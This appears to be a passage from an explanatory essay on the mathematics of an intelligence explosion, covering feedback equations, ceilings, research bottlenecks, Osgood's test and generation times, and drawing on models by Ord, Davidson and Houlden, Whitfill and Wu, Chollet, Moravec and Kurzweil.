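C = (d ± √(d² − 4am)) / (2a)

The lower level is a plateau, to which capability returns after a small disturbance. The higher level is a tipping point. If capability starts below it, it settles at the plateau. If it starts above, feedback overtakes the losses and capability blows up. When m exceeds d²/(4a), the number under the square root is negative, so neither level exists and capability blows up wherever it starts.

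In the next table, a = 0.001 and d = 0.1, which makes the critical value of m equal to 2.5.

| m | Plateau | Tipping point | Outcome from a start at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | stays at zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | levels off at 10 |
| 1.6 | 20 | 80 | levels off at 20 |
| 2.4 | 40 | 60 | levels off at 40 |
| 2.6 | none | none | blows up after 294 years |
| 5 | none | none | blows up after 47 years |

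If there were no losses, any outside supply above zero would be enough for a blow-up. Because there are losses, the supply has to be large enough to carry capability past the range where they are strongest relative to feedback. A supply of m = 2.6 is barely enough. Capability stays between 40 and 60 for 157 of the 294 years, and someone watching during that time would probably think it had leveled off.

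A temporary rise in the outside supply, m, can also have a permanent effect. If m stays at 2.4, capability stays at 40 forever. If m rises to 5 for eight years, capability passes 60 and then blows up, even though m has returned to 2.4.

### Cities

Bettencourt, West and colleagues (2007) used the same kind of equation, without m, for the growth of cities. They started from a scaling law that relates a city's output Y to its population N:

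Y = Y₀N^β

*A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* summarises findings on how quantities in a city scale with its population raised to a power β. It reports that β is below 1 for infrastructure such as roads, about 1 for individual needs such as housing, and above 1 for the results of social contact, such as income and patents. If β is 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its total output by about 2.2 and raises output per head by about 11%.

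The city spends part of its output on maintaining the residents it has and the rest on adding more. If maintaining one resident costs R and adding one costs E, then

dN/dt = (Y₀N^β − RN) / E

With β below 1, the population levels off, much as an animal stops growing at adult size. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* draws the same comparison with biology, where metabolism rises more slowly than body mass. With β above 1, a city too small to cover its upkeep shrinks, and a larger one blows up. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that a city can put off the blow-up through major innovations that reset the equation, but that these resets have to come at ever shorter intervals.

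The equation with β above 1 also implies that larger cities grow by a higher percentage each year. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, using satellite images of the world's cities from 1975 to 2025 and American census records from 1850 to 2020. Large cities grew fastest early in a country's urbanisation, but cities of all sizes later grew at similar rates. Cities compete for the same migrants, so this is not a clean test of how one city would grow alone. Still, it suggests that output can rise faster than population for a long time without accelerating population growth.

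### Ceilings

Losses that grow as C² make even exponential growth level off. Ord gives the standard example, which in the notation used here is

dC/dt = aC − aC²/K = aC(1 − C/K)

This is the logistic equation. Its percentage growth rate starts near a and falls to zero as capability approaches the ceiling, K. To solve it, take the ratio of the capability already reached to the capability still to come, C/(K − C). This ratio grows exponentially at rate a, which gives

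C = K / (1 + ((K − C₀)/C₀) × e^(−at))

Suppose that capability starts at C₀ = 100, the ceiling is K = 10,000 and a = 0.1. After 23 years, capability is 917, compared with 1,000 if it had grown exponentially without a ceiling, so the ceiling would still be hard to detect. Capability reaches half the ceiling after 46 years and 99% of it after 92.

A loop with p = 2 approaches its ceiling far more abruptly. If dC/dt = aC²(1 − C/K) and a = 0.001, the technology again starts out growing by about 10 units a year. Capability takes 9.2 years to reach 1,000, but only another 1.6 years to reach 9,900. Almost all of the climb happens just before the plateau, so an early slowdown would give very little warning.

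Ord describes several kinds of ceiling:

- Physics limits any intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and the solar system has only one star to power its computers.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same amount of computing power.
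- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
- The first AI in the chain may have weaknesses that stop progress earlier than any of these.

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the first of these limits, and that different explosions could stop at different levels. Discussions of the subject sometimes assume instead that an explosion would end only at that limit, with something close to perfect rationality.

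The kind of ceiling also determines how much outside innovation helps. Outsiders can't raise a ceiling set by the laws of physics, but they can raise others by inventing a new kind of chip or algorithm, or by collecting new data. If they raise the ceiling K by a constant amount every year, capability eventually rises linearly with it, because the self-improving system quickly reaches each new ceiling and can't improve further until K rises again.

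### A simulated explosion with a limit

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought sets a limit on how efficient AI training can become. It begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems, all as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant, so all further progress comes from software, up to that limit.

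Each doubling of software takes a time that depends on the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(q(1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and q is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to the amount of research labour at one time. Davidson and Houlden made r fall by a constant amount with every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero exactly at the limit. They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

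| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research at the start, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to parallel labour, q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They equate each factor of ten with one year of AI progress at recent rates. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years' worth of progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth did. When they modelled a gradual build-up to full automation, the second figure rose to 32%, partly because that version starts further from the limit.

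In a typical run, most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. A year at eight times the old pace produces eight years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden count this as four years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to growing computing power. The feedback adds little, since with the median values the first doubling takes 11 days and the next is only about 3% faster.

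The limit also starts to slow progress long before software gets near it. If r starts at 1.2 and falls towards zero as software approaches the limit, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, measured in factors of ten, and progress stops accelerating. When the limit is eleven factors of ten away, this happens after fewer than two. If r starts at 2.4, progress keeps accelerating for more than half of the distance.

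The weakest input is the estimate of the distance to the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations to train, and a human's lifetime of learning about 10^24. Allowing for error, they estimate that human learning is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient. They then list ways to improve on human learning, guessing, for example, that higher-quality data could make it 3 to 300 times as efficient and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100 times. Together, the listed improvements add 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they cut the top of this range to 10 because some gains may overlap.

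They admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. Their best historical comparison is a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years, far smaller than the gains they assume are still available. They also don't know how r would fall. It could drop steeply while software is still far from its limit, if further progress needs huge experiments, or it could stay high until software has almost reached that limit.

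The estimate for three years of progress in one year would hold despite a fairly large error in the distance to the limit, because even the nearest limit they consider is six years of progress away. But they mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt such an explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. If Erdil and Barnett are right, software alone can't deliver even three years of progress, however large the initial speed-up.

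### When AI improves only one part

A system can also level off because AI improves only some of its parts. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of these processes and A is the overall efficiency, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ are both 2, so A is 1 and each process accounts for half of the cost. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, A rises to 1.82. A hundredfold improvement raises A to only 1.98, and even an infinite one can't raise it above 2.

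Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which Interconnects applies to research with many AI agents. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot, but few people can find useful work for thirty or forty every day, and hardly anyone for several hundred. The essay adds that agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so extra agents increasingly repeat each other's work.

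Now let outside researchers improve the first process by a constant 0.2 a year, while AI doubles the efficiency of the second every year.

| Year | A₁ (outside progress) | A₂ (AI progress) | Overall efficiency A | Rise in A over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.85 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 3 | 64 | 2.87 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4 | 2,048 | 3.99 | 0.20 |

Progress is fast for a few years and then slows to the outside rate. If A₂ blew up on some date, A would equal A₁ on that date. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and consider it very likely in AI, because AI is better at improving some parts of model training than others. They expect the largest gains where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

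A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has a low ceiling of its own. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

The spurt doesn't have to end if AI learns to improve the first process too. A bottleneck is therefore less permanent than a physical ceiling, and forecasts based on a bottleneck depend on which tasks AI can't yet do.

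### Does computing power limit AI research?

The most disputed bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI supplies a thousand times as much thinking while the number of computers stays the same, how much research speeds up depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. The equation for A₁ and A₂ has a σ of 1/2.

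Whitfill and Wu worked out what each case implies for a self-improving AI with fixed computing power. The next table adds a numerical example in which thinking and computing power are equally important at first. λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking | Condition for a blow-up |
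|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | β below 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | β below 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | β below λ/2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | β below λ |

With σ below 1, the technology blows up only if ideas get easier to find as it advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause a blow-up too. The bottleneck makes research effort approach a fixed maximum, but the technology doesn't level off. It keeps growing as it would with a fixed human staff, where p is 1 − β.

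To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes.

They then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the company's largest models, and estimated a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking and experiments are perfect complements.

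The estimates conflict because they use two prices that moved in opposite directions. Computing power got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. By either measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were replacing people with it, but if it was getting more expensive, they must have found it hard to do without.

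Neither estimate settles the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant in their data, although that number is one of the two inputs they want to compare. They based the ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

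The first estimate also depends on how one prices computing power. A different calculation lowers it to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The answer may depend on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could reliably predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI that got steadily better at such predictions would ease the bottleneck even if σ were low. More efficient algorithms wouldn't have this effect, because companies would use them to make their largest models more powerful too.

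In interviews reported by Forethought, AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If σ were 0.5 and progress were proportional to research effort, their guess would imply that unlimited thinking could speed up research at most about 13-fold. So even if computing power and thinking are complements, more thinking might still produce a large one-off jump in the speed of research. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses the borderline case of σ = 1, in which the jump has no upper limit.

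### Chollet's case for linear progress

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems generally run into bottlenecks. When one part of a system improves itself, he wrote, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He noted that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet still advances at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

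Chollet had given a mathematical version of the argument five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012). In his model, each new field contains a limited number of discoveries, and each discovery has a random value and takes a random amount of work. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that can fit into a single career. In his simulation, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

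Chollet concluded from this that the value of discoveries falls exponentially. He imagined an AI that works faster by putting every discovery into its own code. Each discovery is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a limit. Its speed therefore stops rising, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. If someone supplies it with exponentially growing resources, it can make linear progress, which is how Chollet explains the history of science.

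Chollet's figures don't support an exponential decline. The second researcher contributed 61% less than the first, but the third contributed only 21% less than the second. A steady 61% decline would have left the third with about 120 points. The limit on the AI's knowledge follows from the assumption that discoveries lose value exponentially. Chollet himself says that progress would be proportional to effort if a field had infinitely many discoveries. He also allows for new fields, but assumes that they get harder to find in the same way.

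Whether science progresses linearly is also hard to test without a scale for measuring progress. Chollet relies mostly on judgements, for example that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. But exponential progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, would also show equal advances in equal periods.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to the claim that bottlenecks always make growth linear is the world economy. Many parts of it could have become bottlenecks, but it has grown exponentially, so people must have either increased each necessary input or found a way to do without it. This is a good reply to the claim, but it doesn't show that a self-improving system can keep growing exponentially without help, because the economy's growth also relied on a growing population.

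He largely agrees with Chollet that science has been linear in recent decades, but blames this on human bureaucracy. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast without getting faster computers, progress might speed up 50-fold, whereas giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up at most fivefold. In the table above, a 50-fold gain from a thousand times the thinking would put σ slightly above 1. If, as Chollet holds, human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, the gain would be close to zero.

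### Narrow skills that accelerate without broad ones

So far a single number, C, has stood for everything a technology can do. Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into the narrow skills that help improve algorithms and the broad skills useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skills feed back into AI research, so they can accelerate while the broad ones don't.

Suppose the narrow loop has a return exponent of 1.2, so the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Broad skills also improve as algorithms get better, but their response to efficiency gains weakens by 0.3% for every 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that these two effects can be added, giving 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, the percentage growth rate of broad skills falls even as the algorithms improve ever faster.

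Broad skills could fall behind if they need data that better algorithms can't replace. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Even with unlimited effective computing power, a system trained this way might not do well at tasks whose results are hard to judge. Interconnects describes a related gap in AI research, where agents are good at improving a single measurable score but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together.

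If narrow skills accelerate first, Cunningham and colleagues expect the effects to concentrate in areas such as software, games and mathematics, with slower progress in messier work. Broad skills could then start to accelerate too if an AI that is good only at optimising algorithms discovered one that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while people use it.

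## What it takes to blow up

If a technology's speed of improvement follows a power law, the border between endless growth and blow-up lies at p = 1. The conditions for a blow-up change if the speed follows a different function. They also change because the speed rises in steps, since each new version takes time to build.

### Adding up the time to infinity

Write f(C) for the speed at which capability rises when its level is C:

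dC/dt = f(C)

Each small gain dC takes dC/f(C) years. Adding up these times all the way from the starting level C₀ gives the time it takes to reach infinity:

T = ∫ dC/f(C), from C₀ to ∞

If T is finite, capability passes every level before that date, but if T is infinite, it never blows up, however fast it grows. The only other requirement for blow-up is that f stays above zero, since capability stops growing if f reaches zero. For f = aC^p, the integral is finite only when p is above 1, and it then equals the blow-up date given earlier.

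Mathematicians call this Osgood's test. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) traces it to work W. F. Osgood published in 1898. The test has uses far from AI. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010), for example, adds random disturbances and applies the result to cracks spreading through rigid surfaces.

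The test also shows that a constant outside supply, m, can bring a blow-up forward but can't cause one that f alone would not produce. Suppose that f is positive and never falls as C rises. There are two cases:

- If f eventually exceeds m, the total speed from then on is less than 2f. The outside supply can at most halve the remaining time, and half of an infinite time is still infinite.
- If f never exceeds m, the total speed never exceeds 2m, so capability is finite at every date.

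Either way, m does not change the outcome unless, as before, the technology starts at a level where f is zero. This proof covers more cases than the comparison with a savings account, which required f to stay below a straight line. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) proves a more general result that lets the outside contribution vary over time.

### Between exponential growth and blow-up

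How much faster than C does the speed have to rise? Ord tries multiplying C by its own logarithm:

dC/dt = aC ln C

The percentage growth rate is now a ln C, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(C ln C) is ln(ln C), which has no upper limit, although it is still only about 3.6 at C = 10^16. Capability therefore takes for ever to reach infinity. Its logarithm grows exponentially, which makes capability itself a double exponential:

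C = C₀^(e^(at))

Squaring the logarithm reverses the outcome. If dC/dt = aC(ln C)², the integral is finite, and capability blows up after 1/(a ln C₀) years.

The next table compares technologies that all start at C = 100 with a speed of 10 units a year.

| Speed proportional to | Years to reach 10^4 | Years to reach 10^8 | Years to reach 10^16 | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 46 | 138 | 322 | never |
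| C ln C | 32 | 64 | 95.8 | never |
| C^1.1 | 37 | 75 | 96.0 | year 100 |
| C(ln C)² | 23 | 35 | 40 | year 46 |

The technology whose self-improvement rate scales as C ln C stays ahead of the one whose rate scales as C^1.1 until both have improved by a factor of 10^14. Four years later, the second is infinite, while the first is still finite and growing.

Blow-ups also differ in how much of the growth comes at the very end. Capability passes 10^16 almost six years before the blow-up with C(ln C)², but only about three microseconds before it with p = 2 and the same start.

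Ord shows that growth at the rate C ln C ln(ln C) is triple exponential and does not blow up, but that raising the last factor to any power above 1 causes a blow-up. The same holds for longer chains of logarithms, so adding logarithms narrows the gap between rates that blow up and rates that don't, without closing it.

A feedback term like C ln C could arise if C is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of C. Ord finds this plausible but fragile. If ideas also get a little harder to find, so that the speed is proportional to C^0.9 ln C, growth eventually becomes slower than exponential.

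### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Forecasters studied this border long before AI could do research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, and that the price of computing halved every four years. After forty years, 100 million dollars would buy ten thousand such machines, which he took to match the whole computer science community. An AI budget of ten million dollars a year would then add the equivalent of a tenth of that community in its first year.

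With a constant human community and a constant budget, all the acceleration comes from the falling price of computing. Once the AI systems equal the human community, the price halves every two years instead of every four. This gives the p = 2 equation from earlier, which blows up after 11 years.

Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" but thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 within those 11 years was very likely. In his equation, the community takes 5.3 years to double and reaches a hundred times its original size six weeks before the blow-up, when the price of computing is halving every 15 days. He recognised that such rapid halving was the critical assumption, since progress up to 1985 had depended on radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits.

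In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts can communicate better than human scientists. That would make the feedback stronger than p = 2.

Moravec tried weakening the feedback to see when the blow-up would disappear. His first model, in which computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, treats innovations as independent, so that each one multiplies the effect of the others. But Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He kept the constant human contribution and tried weaker links between knowledge, W, and computing power, V:

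dW/dt = 1 + V

Growth is exponential if V = W. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, then V = W², and W equals tan(t), which blows up. Moravec was surprised that such modest feedback caused a blow-up. He could not solve the cases in between and guessed that growth just short of a blow-up would be too fast to compute.

It turned out to be easy to compute. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found these solutions, all starting from x = 1:

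| dx/dt | x at time t | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| x^1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | t = 100 |
| x(1 + ln x) | e^(e^t − 1) | never |
| x(1 + ln x)² | e^(t/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |

Substituting the solutions back into the equations confirms them. The first row applies his general formula for exponents slightly above 1. As the exponent falls towards 1, the blow-up comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

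The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred growth without a blow-up. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives double exponential growth in two ways. In the first, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources devoted to it. This feedback is linear, so knowledge grows exponentially if those resources are constant. If the resources themselves grow exponentially, knowledge grows as a double exponential, with the extra acceleration coming from outside the feedback loop.

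Kurzweil's second route is a network effect. He argues that a network of n users is worth about log n to each of them, and so n log n in total. Applied to knowledge, this gives

dW/dt = W + W ln W

The appendix gives the solution as e^(e^t), but for a start at W = 1 it should be e^(e^t − 1). This error changes the level by a constant factor but not the kind of growth. Kurzweil's choice of n log n for the value of a network matters much more. He rejects Bob Metcalfe's older estimate of n². With n², the same argument would give a speed proportional to W² and therefore a blow-up.

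Kurzweil's evidence was that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century and every year by 2005. These figures don't favour a double exponential over a blow-up. If the doubling time kept falling at that pace, it would reach zero around 2050, and in a power-law blow-up the doubling time falls linearly to zero.

He also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But double-exponential growth would also exceed finite resources. The technology with C ln C in the earlier table passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after 170 years. Finite resources are a reason to expect a ceiling whichever equation describes growth below it.

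### Why each round has to get shorter

All of these models assume that every gain in capability immediately speeds up improvement. In reality, someone has to design, build and test a better chip or AI model before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that whether a blow-up is possible depends largely on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes.

Suppose first that every round takes a year, and that capability rises by f(C) in each:

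next C = C + f(C)

If f(C) = C² and capability starts at C = 1, the continuous equation, dC/dt = C², blows up after one year. In yearly rounds, capability instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after six years it exceeds ten trillion. This is faster than any exponential, but it can't blow up, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large f is.

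The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, such as a day or a second. It also holds if work is continuous but takes effect only after a fixed delay, because the speed over the next delay period then depends on capability the technology has already reached, which is finite.

A blow-up needs infinitely many rounds of improvement before a fixed date. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. But rounds can shrink towards zero without all fitting into a finite time. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, a hundred rounds take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

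Having infinitely many rounds isn't enough either, because their gains might add up to a finite amount. Ord's theorem combines the two conditions. Capability blows up if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the steps in capability add up to infinity.

The table gives an example of each way to fail, followed by a success.

| Length of round n, in years | What happens to capability in round n | Outcome |
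|---|---|---|
| 1/n | multiplied by 2^C | unbounded growth, no blow-up |
| 1/2^(n−1) | rises by 1/2^(n−1) | total gain of 2 within two years |
| 1/n^1.01 | rises by 1/n | blow-up after about 101 years |

The technology in the first row improves by enormous factors, but its rounds don't get shorter quickly enough for a blow-up. In the second row, the technology completes infinitely many improvements in two years but gains almost nothing from the later ones. In the third, it blows up even though its steps shrink. Its first hundred rounds take 5.1 years, compared with 5.2 in the first row, so a blow-up would be hard to detect in the early rounds.

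A constant outside supply can't make up for a failure of either condition. If the rounds have a fixed length, the supply keeps capability rising forever, but capability never reaches infinity in finite time. If all the rounds fit into two years, outsiders add only a finite amount, 2m, in that time.

The theorem also explains why a shrinking doubling time is a poor warning sign of blow-up. In the example with yearly rounds, capability doubles about 22 times in the sixth year and 43 times in the seventh, so its average doubling time falls from 17 days to 8 and keeps falling towards zero. Capability still doesn't blow up, because the generation time remains a year.

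Faster computers could in principle shorten the rounds. If AI researchers design the chips they run on, a chip that is twice as fast halves the time they need to design the next one. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would all fit into four years. The speed doesn't have to double each time. As Ord reports, Moravec found that chips of generation n need to be more than about n times as fast as the first. A factor of n is not enough, but a factor of n² would fit all the rounds into 3.3 years.

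But factories, experiments and training runs take time. Ord describes loops that take decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips), months (finding better ways to train models) and seconds (improving the software scaffold around a model). The shortest loops improve only a small part of the whole. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes if nothing else about it improves. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, a strong loop normally produces super-exponential growth without a blow-up, an outcome that was a narrow exception in the continuous equations.

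### A breakthrough every second

A well-known illustration of an intelligence explosion depends on rounds of improvement that get shorter without limit. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, first published in 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that starts on 1 January at a rate of forty breakthroughs a year, or one every nine days. Each breakthrough makes it 10% faster, so each takes less time than the one before.

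Alexander calls this feedback loop exponential, but it is a blow-up. The first breakthrough takes 9.125 days, and each later one takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. The total time for all of them is

9.125 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 9.125 × 11 ≈ 100 days

Infinitely many breakthroughs would therefore happen by about 11 April. Speed grows exponentially with the number of breakthroughs, but its growth over time is close to the equation with p = 2, because a faster AI makes more breakthroughs per day and each one adds more speed than the last.

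In Alexander's account, the AI reaches a rate of one breakthrough per second late on 29 March. This is closer to what happens if each breakthrough shortens the next interval by 10%, rather than raising the AI's speed by 10%. The shrinking intervals add up to about 91 days. If speed rises by 10% instead, the AI makes its 143rd breakthrough about 100 days after the start. The next one takes less than a second, and the AI's speed becomes infinite about 10 seconds after the 143rd.

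Both of Ord's conditions hold in this example, since the intervals add up to a finite time and the gains in speed add up to infinity. The doubtful assumption is that thinking faster shortens every part of making a breakthrough. If each breakthrough also required an hour-long experiment, there would be at most 24 a day and no blow-up.

### When only the scale goes to infinity

A measurement can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening to the technology. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake.

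Suppose that a machine fails at 10% of its tasks and that engineers cut this rate by one percentage point every year.

| Year | Failure rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | infinite |

The last column follows dC/dt = 0.01C² exactly, so it blows up with p = 2, even though the machine only improved steadily until it stopped making mistakes. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical.

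Ord compares this with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained one infinity at the edge and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came from their choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

If capability blows up, its logarithm does too, but a measure of capability with a maximum value can't. For example, if the time between failures blows up, reliability only rises toward 100%.

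METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has a similar problem. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do tasks like those in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn less efficiently than a person or lack creativity, and a better system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the current benchmark couldn't measure an infinite horizon. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would make the feedback loop much shorter, since the horizon measures duration and not speed.

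A blow-up can also be impossible because of how capability is measured. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring it by how close an AI's errors on a set of benchmarks are to the lowest possible levels. If they have set those levels correctly, their scale has a maximum, so capability on it can never go to infinity, whatever the AI can do outside the benchmarks.

### What measurements over a finite range can show

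Jafari and colleagues want AI developers to test for a blow-up using records they already keep, such as power use and benchmark scores. A developer would use these to estimate the percentage change in the speed of improvement when capability rises by 1%. The developer could certify a system as safe if the test showed no danger, and shut it down automatically if it crossed a threshold.

Ord cautions that whether capability blows up depends on the integral of 1/f(C) to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels a technology has already reached. Growth can become much faster or fade beyond those levels.

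An elasticity above 1 doesn't guarantee a blow-up, as the functions with logarithms show:

| Speed proportional to | Elasticity at C = 100 | Elasticity at C = 10^4 | Elasticity at C = 10^16 | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ln C | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.03 | no |
| C^1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | yes |
| C(ln C)² | 1.43 | 1.22 | 1.05 | yes |

Watching how the elasticity changes helps a little, but the elasticity falls towards 1 in both the first and last rows, and only the technology in the last row blows up.

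An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a blow-up either. Suppose the speed is √C + C²/10^12. Between C = 1 and C = 1 million, the second term adds at most 0.1% to the speed, and the elasticity is almost exactly 1/2. Someone who measured that whole range would conclude that returns diminish strongly, even though the second term overtakes the first at C = 100 million and capability eventually blows up.

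Jafari and colleagues state that their elasticity doesn't depend on how people weight or rescale the benchmarks, but it does change if someone moves the scale's zero point. A technology that grows by 10% a year has an elasticity of 1. If someone adds 100 to every reading, a true level of 100 becomes a reading of 200. A 1% rise in that reading is 2 units, or 2% of the true level. The speed therefore rises by 2% and the measured elasticity is 2, which makes exponential growth look like a strong case for a blow-up.

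Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. The conclusion is stronger if there are independent reasons to expect a particular kind of equation, such as a power law. But near the border, small differences in the feedback produce completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

Generation times may be easier to interpret, because a minimum generation time rules out a blow-up whatever the elasticity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their loops take, especially the main training run and the later stage in which a model learns from tasks with checkable answers. But past measurements can't show how short a loop will become. That depends on which parts of the work take a fixed amount of time.

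### An explosion in four phases

Ord considers it plausible that generation times would stop falling before capability reaches its ceiling. If each round also improves capability by a constant percentage, an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the percentage growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
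3. The rounds approach their minimum length. Capability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, whether from physics, data or the design of the system, and levels off.

Alexander's example can illustrate the last three. Suppose that each breakthrough takes at least a day and that the AI's speed cannot exceed a million times its starting level. The intervals between breakthroughs shrink to a day by about 1 April, when the AI is ten times as fast as at the start. The blow-up would follow about ten days later without the one-day minimum, but the minimum limits growth to 10% a day. Growth is then exponential, and a further thousandfold gain takes 72 days. If the ceiling had no effect until the AI reached it, the AI would get there at the end of July.

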